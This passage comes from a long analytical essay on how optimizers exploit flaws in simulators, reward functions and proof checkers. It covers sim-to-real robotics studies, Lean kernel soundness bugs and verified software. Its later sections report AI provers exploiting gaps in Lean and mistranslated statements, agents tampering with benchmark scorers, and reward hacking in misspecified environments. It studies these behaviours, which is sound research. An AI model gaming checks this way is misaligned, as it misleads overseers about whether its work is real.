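Designers can reduce this drawback by loosening the restriction as the model improves. Janner and colleagues did so when they lengthened the hopping robot's runs, and Jiang and colleagues found that the best horizon grows with the amount of data. But this requires collecting more data. Ha and Schmidhuber could learn their model from random play because the game was simple. They explain that in harder environments, an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned the skills to get there.

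For such cases, they suggest rewarding the agent in the real environment for going where the model predicts badly. This is the uncertainty penalty with its sign reversed, and it resembles the error reward that Dann and colleagues later used to improve simulators. Designers can therefore use the same kind of estimate to reward uncertainty while they collect data, and then to penalize it when they need a policy that works.

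### When the price is worth paying

Whether to restrict the search depends mostly on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a restricted search produces a gait that will certainly cover 9 metres on the real robot. An unrestricted search produces one that covers 14 metres with probability p and otherwise falls over at the start. If the only harm from a fall is the lost distance, the unrestricted gait is better on average when p is above 0.64. If a fall also causes damage as bad as losing 50 metres, p has to be above 0.92. Designers would rarely have grounds for that much confidence after a long search in a simulator with known flaws.

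If designers can test the gait cheaply on a spare robot, they don't need to guess p, and restricting the optimizer helps them much less. Restriction is most useful when trials are dangerous or expensive and the records already contain good behaviour. For example, a hospital may have records of treatments by competent doctors, and even a small, reliable improvement on those treatments would be valuable.

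Restricting the optimizer is a poor choice when the search is meant to find something new. The physicists with the carbon model were looking for unknown arrangements, and a search that stayed close to known ones would probably have missed most of them.

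## The view that an environment can be proved sound

Designers wouldn't need to restrict a search if they could prove that the simulator had no flaws. Such a proof is rarely possible for a physical machine, but it exists in some settings, where it holds even if the searcher is far more capable than the people who built the environment.

### Games with exact rules

A chess simulator only has to reproduce the rules of chess, so a program that implements them correctly has no fidelity error in any position, including the vast majority that nobody has ever seen. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself in such programs, and its moves have the same effect on a physical board.

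The remaining danger is a coding bug. A good check is to count every legal sequence of a given number of moves from a position and compare the total with those from independently written programs. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two, 8,902 of three and 4,865,609 of five, counting each player's turn as a move. A single wrongly allowed move changes the total. No pawn can promote before the ninth move, so shorter counts from the starting position don't test promotion. Programmers therefore also count from positions that involve the rarer rules, which are few enough in chess for a person to list.

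A program is exact only for one set of rules. Go has several rule sets, which differ on repeated positions and scoring, so a policy that wins under one could lose under another. An exact copy also keeps any mistakes in the original, so if the Q\*bert bug was in the game itself, a perfect emulator has to reproduce it.

### Proof checkers

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers the factors 83 and 97. A verifier only has to multiply them. The number 8,053 is prime, so no prover, however clever, can supply factors that pass the same check.

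Proof assistants apply this idea to mathematics. Lean, which many AI researchers use, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs. It converts each proof into a complete series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that the search for a proof may go badly and the tools that help write it may have bugs, but only the kernel can accept a theorem. If the kernel is correct, a stronger prover can prove more true theorems but no false ones.

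### An interactive proof, step by step

Some claims have no known proof short enough to read. A verifier can still check many of them by questioning the prover and keeping some random choices secret. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised a simple example in the 1980s.

A graph is a set of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. Suppose a prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. Each round then has four steps:

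1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier relabels the chosen graph's dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers "A" or "B".
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim.

Let A be the path 1–2–3–4, and let B be a star in which dot 1 is joined to dots 2, 3 and 4. If the verifier sends a graph with the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3, an honest prover can tell that it came from A because no dot has three lines, and the same check gives the prover the right answer in every round.

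Suppose the claim is false because B is really the path 1–3–2–4. There are 12 ways to label a path of four dots, and randomly relabelling either graph produces each with equal probability. The graph the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can guess the coin correctly only half the time. Its chance of passing every round is 1 in 1,024 for 10 rounds, about one in a million for 20, and about one in a trillion for 40.

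The verifier could settle the question by looking if there were only four dots, but the number of ways to relabel 1,000 dots has more than 2,500 digits. Even then, the verifier only has to shuffle some labels and check one answer in each round.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that protocols of this kind exist for every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, even if the solution takes an astronomical time. One such problem is deciding who can force a win in a board game of suitably limited length. Shamir's protocol turns the claim into a series of claims about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if the verifier picks from a billion values, a false polynomial passes one test with a probability of at most one in 100 million. Over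 100 such tests, a cheat's chance of success is at most one in a million.

### Why these guarantees hold

In all these cases, people can write down exactly what counts as correct in a short specification. The rules cover every move the searcher is allowed to make, including absurd ones, and the searcher can't alter the checker or see its secret choices.

A correct chess program has e(s, a) = 0 for every state and action, in the notation of the coverage argument. The sum Σ d·e is then zero whatever the policy's occupancy, even if the policy visits states the tests never reached. The optimizer's curse also disappears if the program plays out each game in full, because the result contains no error to select. An interactive proof allows some error, but the verifier can make it arbitrarily small by adding rounds.

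The guarantee depends on all three conditions. A prover that could see the verifier's coin flips would pass every round even with a false claim, much as agents in badly isolated benchmarks can tamper with their own scorers.

### Verified compilers and servers

Software provides evidence of how well such proofs work in practice. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and a wrong translation can go unnoticed for years. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers ran each program through several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated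 others.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers used a proof assistant to prove that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), say that CompCert did not have the middle-stage bugs they found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. The wrong translations in earlier versions came from parts that the proof did not cover.

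This is unusually good evidence, because the same tests had found errors in every other compiler. But it covers only programs that Csmith can generate. jifengwu2k (2022), in *Paper Reading*, notes that these contained no strings, recursion, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory allocation, all of which are common in real programs.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three multi-server systems with machine-checked proofs. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

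The bugs came from false assumptions that the verified parts relied on. Lecture notes from MIT, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list where such assumptions enter. For example, the verified code depends on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and people can misuse the verification tool. The specification can also be too weak, perhaps because it doesn't rule out a server carrying out the same request twice.

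*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a recent case of the same pattern. Fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The zlib theorem shown in Lean's June 2026 slides states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem doesn't cover a malicious file that zlib never compressed, and no theorem about the program covers errors in the runtime.

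Together, these studies suggest that proofs remove flaws from the parts they cover. The remaining flaws tend to be at the edges of those parts, so designers can concentrate their tests there. But an optimizer can still find a flaw there if it gains from it, however good the proof of everything else is.

### AI provers and wrong statements

AI provers put proof checkers under much heavier pressure than human mathematicians do. Developers train these systems by reinforcement learning and often reward every proof that Lean accepts, so an invalid proof also earns reward if Lean accepts it.

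The easiest flaw to exploit is in the formal statement being proved. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement means what its writer intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A person who translates an ordinary problem without allowing for this can produce a theorem that is false or far too easy.

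Automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks raised 4,833 warnings. The versions contained about 10,000 problems in all, with some problems appearing in several versions. For 398 of the warnings, a machine could confirm a serious defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. One CombiBench problem was to find the smallest period of a repeating pattern, but its statement did not exclude zero. Every pattern trivially repeats with period zero, so the assumptions could never all hold, and any conclusion followed from them.

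Provers do exploit such mistakes. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Bad statements can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed problems that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

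### Proofs that bypass the kernel

Even when the theorem is stated correctly, the software around the kernel can report success for a proof the kernel never properly checked. In some versions of Lean, the command "apply?" could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an AI prover, learned to exploit this flaw.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often it did so on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a set based on a university mathematics competition. They tried two methods. One sampled complete proofs independently, and the other was a tree search that used Lean's verdicts to decide which proof plans to develop. They then asked Lean to list the assumptions behind every accepted proof, which exposed any hidden gap:

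| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before audit | Problems solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With four times as many attempts, the tree search solved nine more problems legitimately, but false successes also rose from 11 to 19. Each figure comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang don't claim that tree search itself causes the false successes. Two other provers produced no false successes under the same audit. The audit takes one extra line of code per proof, so this flaw is easy to catch once designers know about it.

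### Errors in the kernel

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions before discarding it. An invalid expression in that part could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

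Lean's users can use a stricter tool called comparator for proofs they don't trust. It checks a proof against a trusted copy of the statement. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the exploit worked even with comparator. The false proof passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, because it also exploited an unrelated bug in that kernel. The current version of nanoda no longer had that bug, and Lean's developers fixed their own within hours of the report.

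This was one of several discoveries that year. The notes for the previous release describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The company had used GPT-5.6 to find the flaw, which was in Lean's text-handling code rather than its kernel.

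Defenders of proof checkers can point out that these were implementation errors, not flaws in Lean's logic, and that a bad proof must now get past several kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena tests independently written checkers on invalid proofs that they should reject. But designers can't multiply the checkers' error rates to estimate how often a bad proof would pass them all, since a searcher can build one proof that exploits a bug in each. Checkers may also share code or ideas. According to the postmortem, another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

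In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI proof will pass comparator and then fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. Max expects that one will. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks people will catch the cheats sooner, mainly because any proof that reaches comparator's final check has become an inert data file, which experts can safely inspect in many ways.

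### Guarantees about the physical world

Proving things about machines that act in the world is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the world's rules. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general approach that combines a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in that model, either as a proof or as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Martinez Suñe, who defends the approach, stresses that it doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

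Critics answer that a proof about a world model inherits the model's errors. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes separate, substantial gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A perfect proof that Cassie never falls in a simulator that models its feet as points would not narrow the gap between the simulator and the real robot.

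Proponents reply that a model can bound outcomes instead of predicting them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model that, where feasible, "conservatively overapproximates" the relevant effects, meaning it includes everything that might happen and probably some things that can't.

Acosta and colleagues tossed a cube and fitted friction coefficients ranging from 0.10 to 0.36, while the real value was 0.18. A cube that starts sliding flat at one metre per second travels v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. That is 14 centimetres at the highest fitted value, 51 at the lowest and 28 at the real one. Suppose a policy has to release the cube at that speed so that it stops as close as possible to the edge of a table without falling off. If the policy trains in a simulator with the highest friction, it will release the cube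 about 14 centimetres from the edge, and the real cube will fall off. A conservative model allows every friction value in the range, so the policy has to leave 51 centimetres. The real cube then stops safely, but 23 centimetres short of the edge.

More generally, let the model give a set of possible next states for each state and action, and let J_min(π) be the lowest total reward that any path through those sets can give policy π. If the sets always contain the true next state, then

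J_min(π) ≤ J(π)

for every policy. The optimizer can pick whichever policy has the highest J_min, and that policy will do at least as well in the target. Its score can be too low but never too high, so the optimizer's curse can't cause disappointment.

### Whether the bounds can be both true and useful

The inequality fails if the true next state ever lies outside the set. For example, on a wet table with a friction coefficient of 0.05, the cube would slide more than a metre. An optimizer will tend to favour states where the sets are too narrow, just as it tends to favour states where uncertainty penalties are too small. Still, designers may find it easier to establish that friction is above 0.10 than to predict every slide to the millimetre, and a single slide outside the range would prove the model wrong.

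Wider sets are more likely to contain the truth, but they may rule out too little. Suppose a model predicts a robot's position to within a millimetre after one step, and each further step enlarges the existing uncertainty by 1 per cent and adds another millimetre. After 100 steps the uncertainty is 17 centimetres. After 1,000 steps it is about two kilometres, which is too much to rule out a collision with anything nearby. A robot that measures its position as it moves can keep the uncertainty much smaller, but this works only for quantities it can measure.

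Nora Ammann defended the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and critics replied in the comments. One called it "risible" to claim that sound bounds which still rule something out are feasible. The same critic thought monitoring systems while they run was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That last objection seems too strong, because the guarantee for the cube depends on the friction range, and a monitor could stop the machine if friction left that range.

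Another commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, since proponents want the method to cover AI systems that might manipulate people. This is much harder than the case of friction, because designers can measure how far a cube slides, but nobody knows how to list everything a person might do after a conversation. A set that included every possible reaction would include the harmful ones, so the verifier could never approve a system that talks to people.

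The approach is more promising where the target is itself software, because designers can state many of the rules exactly. The results from CompCert suggest that the proofs would be worth having. One participant who broadly agreed with the critics still thought AI could help secure computer systems this way.

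## Whether higher fidelity removes flaws or moves them

Designers usually can't prove that a simulator of a physical machine is right, so they try to make it more accurate by using finer shapes, better friction models and shorter time steps. This might eventually leave an optimizer with nothing to exploit, or it might only change which flaw the optimizer exploits.

### What each answer predicts

An experiment can test whether higher fidelity removes a simulator's flaws or moves them. Designers build several versions of the simulator, each more accurate than the last. They train a new policy in each version with the same amount of search, run it in the target system, and subtract its real score from its simulated score. This gap shrinks from version to version if fidelity removes flaws. If fidelity moves them, the gap stays large even as the simulator's average error falls, because each new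 policy exploits a different flaw.

Average error can't show whether higher fidelity has removed a simulator's flaws or moved them. Suppose a simulator misplaces a walking robot by 1 millimetre on ordinary steps, forwards as often as backwards. It also has the jammed-ankle flaw, which adds 1 centimetre a step and occurs on one test step in 10,000. If designers cut the ordinary error to 0.1 millimetres, the average error falls by 90 per cent, but a policy that shuffles with a jammed ankle for 900 steps still gains nine metres. Fixing only the ankle flaw lowers the average by about 0.1 per cent but removes the nine-metre gap.

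The policy has to be new after each repair. The old exploit usually fails, as BenchJack's first ones did, but another search may find a different one.

### Robots that slid along walls

The most detailed measurements come from indoor navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) trained nine policies in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of buildings. They then scanned a lab room and ran the policies both on a wheeled robot in that room and in a simulated copy of the room.

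Each policy received camera images and a goal's position. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. The policies differed in their camera input and the simulator settings used in training, and each trained for 500 million steps. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts. Each policy made five trips per layout, three times over, in both the real and simulated rooms. That made 810 runs, and the half in the real room took 40.5 hours.

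A trip succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. With the settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. One reason is that all but one of the policies succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, which left little variation to correlate. The correlation was 0.603 for a second score, which also rewards short routes. On that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality.

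The policies had learned to use a flaw in the collision rule. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. The program measured the distance travelled in each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line went through an obstacle. A policy could therefore cut through corners and record a shorter route than any real robot could take. Sliding was a deliberate simplification, common in simulators and video games because it lets people steer smoothly.

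Kadian and colleagues then tested the same policies with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best of the 22 combinations had sliding off and no random error. It raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and for the route score to 0.875, and it reduced the number of reversed pairs to 5.

Nine policies are a small sample. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings using the same nine policies they used to measure the improvement, so the best of 22 correlations is probably too high. Turning off sliding has a clear physical justification, but removing all movement error does not, since real robots move imprecisely. They suggest that their model of this error may have been wrong.

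The route scores for individual policies are better evidence of what a new search would exploit than the rise to 0.844, which can't show this because the policies stayed the same. The three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.77 in the simulated room with sliding on, but 0.61 in the real room. The six trained without sliding averaged 0.50 in the simulated room with sliding off and 0.55 in the real one. The simulated advantage therefore disappeared, and there is no sign that these six gained from another flaw. This supports the view that higher fidelity removes flaws, at least for one room and one kind of search.

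The six policies trained without the flaw did slightly worse on the real robot than the other three. They had also trained with random movement error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the flaw. But it shows that fixing a flaw can make simulated scores more trustworthy without producing better policies.

### A simpler simulator that worked better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found that a less detailed simulator can produce better policies. They trained four-legged robots to navigate buildings in two simulators. The detailed one calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple one ignored the legs and moved the robot's body straight to where its commanded speed would take it.

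They then tested the policies on a real Spot robot, with 15 trips for each kind of training. The policies trained in the simple simulation succeeded on every trip, while those trained in the two detailed simulators succeeded on 40 and 67 per cent.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the simple simulation ran much faster. In one comparison, its policies learned from 500 million steps in three days, while those in the detailed simulation got 50 million in seven days. They also argue that policies trained in the detailed simulation overfitted to its physics. For one robot, policies trained in one detailed simulator succeeded on 49.8 per cent of trips in that simulator but only 22.3 per cent in another, although both used the Bullet physics engine.

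These results don't show that extra fidelity moved the flaws. Policies trained in one detailed simulator succeeded on 20 per cent of trips in simulation and 67 per cent in reality, whereas exploiting the simulator's flaws would have made the simulated score higher. The policies seem to have learned too little rather than learned to exploit those flaws. The more detailed simulation also may not have been closer to the real robot. Spot's manufacturer keeps the code for its walking controller private, so the researchers had to train with a different one. If the real controller follows speed commands well, a simulation that just moves the robot at the commanded speed could predict its path better than a detailed simulation of the wrong controller.

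A little real data improved the simple simulator further. The researchers measured the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speeds 6,000 times and added random errors of the same size to the simulation. The route score on the real robot rose from about 83 to between 88 and 89 out of 100.

The approach works only when a policy can leave the details of movement to a reliable controller. Truong and colleagues say that high-fidelity simulators are essential for learning to walk or handle objects with fingers. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes a compromise for a humanoid robot, whose policy first learns to walk in a simplified model without joint friction, delays or torque limits. The researchers then transfer the policy's behaviour to a detailed model that they have validated extensively.

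### Bumps on a wing

Aircraft design gives a clearer example of flaws that move. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used a program to reshape the cross-section of a wing he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. The program minimized drag at a single lift coefficient, which measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed.

The new shape had much less drag at that lift coefficient and more at others. Air flowing over the wing separates from the surface and forms a small bubble, which causes drag. The optimizer had raised a bump that filled the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes, and the bump increases drag. As Drela increased the number of adjustable parameters from 5 to 40, drag at the chosen lift coefficient fell further, but the range of conditions in which the wing improved shrank to almost nothing.

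He then had the program minimize average drag at two lift coefficients, and later at six. Each wing had one bump per chosen point, with low drag at those points and higher drag between them. But the differences were smaller with two points than with one, and much smaller with six. The two-point wing was still worse in practice than the original, while the six-point wing seemed slightly better over part of the range. Adding points therefore moved the defects and created more of them, but made each one milder.

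Drela expected the bumps to blend into a smooth surface with enough points. He concluded that the number of points must grow in proportion to the number of design parameters, because more parameters let the optimizer shape the wing on a finer scale. Six points might be enough for an optimizer with ten parameters but far too few for one with 90.

Drela blamed how he had posed the problem, not the flow program, which may have calculated the drag correctly at each chosen point. The wing is therefore an example of a bad score rather than a simulator flaw. The comparison is still useful because a simulator that matches recordings of a few motions may also be wrong for motions in between.

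### Why contact solvers approximate

Contact is where added detail in a robot simulator is hardest to get right. In the standard model, which Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) describe in *Contact Models in Robotics*, hard objects obey three laws. The first is that they can't overlap, and that they push each other apart only while they touch. If g is the gap between them and λ is the pushing force, then

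g ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and g·λ = 0

The second law limits friction to μλ, where μ is the friction coefficient. Under the third law, when objects slide, friction opposes the sliding with a force of exactly μλ.

These laws are awkward to compute. When the gap is zero, the force can have any value from zero upwards, so a program can't calculate the force from the gap alone. The allowed combinations of gap and force also form an L shape. A gap of 1 millimetre with no force is allowed, and so is no gap with a force of 10 newtons, but the point halfway between them is not. Fast, reliable solvers generally need problems in which such halfway points are allowed, so many physics engines change the laws slightly.

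*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes the trade-offs in different physics engines. Bullet and PhysX are among the engines that replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, which makes friction too strong towards the corners. For example, if a program limits friction separately along two axes, an object sliding diagonally can experience 41 per cent too much friction.

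MuJoCo is one of several simulators that keep the round friction limit but let objects push each other before they touch, which leaves a false gap between them. The gap equals the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With a step of 2 milliseconds and a coefficient of 0.5, a foot sliding at one metre per second floats 1 millimetre above the floor. A step ten times shorter reduces the gap to 0.1 millimetres but needs ten times as many steps.

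Other refinements add settings. A simulator moves objects in finite steps, so they can sink into each other slightly. Many engines correct this by adding an outward speed proportional to the depth. If the correction is set to remove a fifth of the overlap in one step of 2 milliseconds, an object that has sunk 1 millimetre gets an outward speed of 10 centimetres per second. A policy could exploit this speed to move without using its own energy, as Cheney's soft robots did with a similar correction.

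Le Lidec and colleagues describe another problem with several contacts at once. When a rigid table stands on four legs, its weight can be divided between them in many ways that produce the same motion. An engine can arrive at one division by treating the contacts as slightly springy, but someone then has to set the stiffness, and designers may be unable to measure the right value. The code for each new feature can also have bugs.

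Better solvers remove some errors. In a test that dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a floor, the robot stayed above the surface in the Dojo simulator but sank into it by tens of millimetres in MuJoCo. But the three laws assume perfectly rigid objects, so even a perfect solution leaves out the way real objects bend.

### What finer contact models changed

*Factory* (2022) introduced a robot assembly simulator with much more contact detail, accurate and fast enough to handle nuts and bolts. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used it to train a robot arm to put pegs into holes with about half a millimetre to spare. Parts still sometimes passed into each other in the simulator, and the researchers warned that a policy could exploit this.

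The researchers left the overlaps in the simulation, but their program measured the deepest one in each training episode, ignored episodes in which it exceeded 1 millimetre, and reduced the reward for smaller overlaps. Policies trained this way inserted the peg in about 85 to 88 per cent of simulated trials, even when the researchers counted only successes with less than half a millimetre of overlap. Policies trained without the rule stayed below 40 per cent, even when every success counted. The overlaps seem to have kept those policies from learning the task well, rather than giving them falsely high scores.

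Across all the assembly tasks, success rates were 82 to 99 per cent in simulation and 83 to 99 per cent over 600 real trials. Simulating contact in detail and restricting the search therefore left almost no gap between simulation and reality.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that finer contact models helped its policies transfer to a real robot. But some policies learned delicate strategies, such as turning a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, and these often failed because of small remaining errors in the contact physics. The added detail removed large errors but also gave the optimizer new ways to depend on small ones, since a cruder simulator might never have made such strategies possible.

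Other work supports the value of fidelity more directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports a grasping experiment in which researchers used less than four minutes of real data to find the best-matching simulation model. Eight of ten policies trained with that model succeeded in a real grasp, and none trained with the worst-matching model did. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that realistic images consistently improved real performance and that realistic physics helped less. The unrealistic physics in that study used extreme values for gravity, friction and bounce, so the result shows that gross errors do harm but doesn't show whether small refinements help.

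### Simulated and real rankings in 2026

Researchers now use simulators to compare large robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) presents PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, which rates videos of robots by how far they get with a task. Liu, Shen and colleagues compared the rankings of nine models in simulation and on real robots. Depending on the measure, the rank correlation was between 0.18 and 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Hanging mugs and inserting tubes, which need precise alignment or complex contact, were among the tasks where performance dropped most on real robots.

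These rankings are uncertain. Eight of the nine models succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of their real trials, so a few lucky attempts could change their order. With nine models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.58 or higher about one time in 20.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five models on three simulated benchmarks and a real robot. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results were 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. The study attributes much of the difference to visual and physical realism. But with only five models, swapping two neighbours in a single ranking changes its correlation by 0.1 to 0.4.

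Fine-tuning the models on a small amount of REALM data raised REALM's correlation to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the models still ranked fairly well, but the changes that hurt their performance in simulation matched those that hurt it on the real robot less closely than before any fine-tuning. The study suggests that the models had overfitted to the simulator. A simulator can therefore become a worse guide to real performance even if it hasn't changed.

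A weak correlation can have causes other than exploitation. The model's camera system may handle simulated images poorly, the task may be harder in one setting, or there may be too few trials. To show exploitation, researchers have to find the flaw and check that the policy's score depends on it. Kadian and colleagues did this by turning off sliding. The average route score of the three policies trained with sliding then fell from 0.61 to 0.34 in a larger set of scanned buildings.

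### When flaws shrink and when they move

A full test of whether higher fidelity removes flaws or moves them would train new policies at several levels of fidelity, with the same amount of search at each. None of these studies did this, but they suggest what the answer depends on.

Flaws are likely to shrink when designers can replace wrong behaviour with behaviour they know is correct. Making a simulated robot stop at a wall, for example, requires no new friction or stiffness setting. Flaws also shrink when added accuracy goes to the states that optimized policies visit, or when designers can leave out a part they can't model well. The simple simulation of Spot left out the legs, so policies trained in it could not exploit errors in simulated foot contact.

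Reducing the largest error is more useful than reducing the average. If no step can give a policy more than 1 millimetre of false progress, a trial of 1,000 steps can give it at most one metre. Lowering the limit to 0.1 millimetres lowers that maximum to 10 centimetres, whatever the policy does. The limit is less useful when a small error can change the rest of the trial, for example by causing a robot to fall or stay upright. This is why the safe horizon grows much more slowly than accuracy.

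Flaws are likely to move when designers add detail with settings they can't measure, when success depends on the physics that solvers approximate, or when the optimizer gains freedom faster than designers add checks. Drela's six points would have controlled a weaker optimizer better. A simulator may therefore be accurate enough for one optimizer but not for a stronger one.

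## Whether checks hold against a searcher stronger than their builders

A searcher can be stronger than the people who checked an environment because it makes more attempts, plans better, or understands the environment's code better. Each strength helps it reach different flaws, so a check that holds against a searcher with one strength can fail against a searcher with another.

### Attempts, plans and code

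The earlier flaw needs twenty particular actions, with ten choices each time and no reward until the end. A searcher that makes 100 billion random attempts instead of 100 million still has only a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering it. A better planner might divide the sequence into four stages and detect when each is complete. If each stage takes five actions, it needs about 100,000 tries per stage, or 400,000 in all. A searcher that can read the code may need only one attempt.

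More attempts strengthen both the coverage argument and the optimizer's curse, though the curse grows slowly when errors are independent and normal. Comparing a billion policies instead of a million raises the winner's expected error from 4.9 standard deviations to about 6.1. The extra attempts matter more for finding rare bugs. If one policy in 100 million triggers a large bug, a search of a million policies has a 1 per cent chance of including such a policy, while a search of a billion includes about ten on average.

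The argument about safe horizons is stronger for optimizers that plan further ahead, because a simulator that is safe for an optimizer planning 100 steps ahead may not be safe for one planning 1,000.

The defenders' argument that flaws get exponentially harder to find is weaker against a searcher that understands the code. The argument relies on Böhme and Falk's law, which doesn't cover a searcher that reads the scoring code while the defenders only run a fuzzer. Such a searcher may also learn how to alter the scorer. These strengths don't help a cheating prover against a correctly run interactive proof.

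### Thresholds in 2022

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to measure what happens as searchers get stronger. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards, then scored the results with the reward they really wanted. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. In some tests they also trained agents for longer, or gave them finer control over their actions or better information.

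Five of the nine faulty rewards led to a fall in the true score, which was sudden in four cases. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars instead of the average commute time. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars on the main road kept their speed but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

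A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and no sign that larger ones would drive differently. The faulty reward and the true one were positively correlated in most of the tasks, but this gave little protection, because agents still increased the faulty reward at the expense of the true one.

Most of these cases involved badly designed rewards, but Riverraid had one real simulator bug. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by halting the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. Pan and colleagues don't link this exploit to network size. With the same reward, larger agents typically flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game, so greater ability can also improve performance on the intended task.

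### Two related models

More recent evidence comes from AI agents that use software tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as building a data pipeline, investigating server logs and speeding up a program. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access. A program outside the sandbox recomputed the right answers on hidden data, and the benchmark used fixed rules to search the agent's log for exploits, such as reading the scorer's files or faking an intermediate result. Thaman set up the environment as many public benchmarks do and didn't plant the shortcuts.

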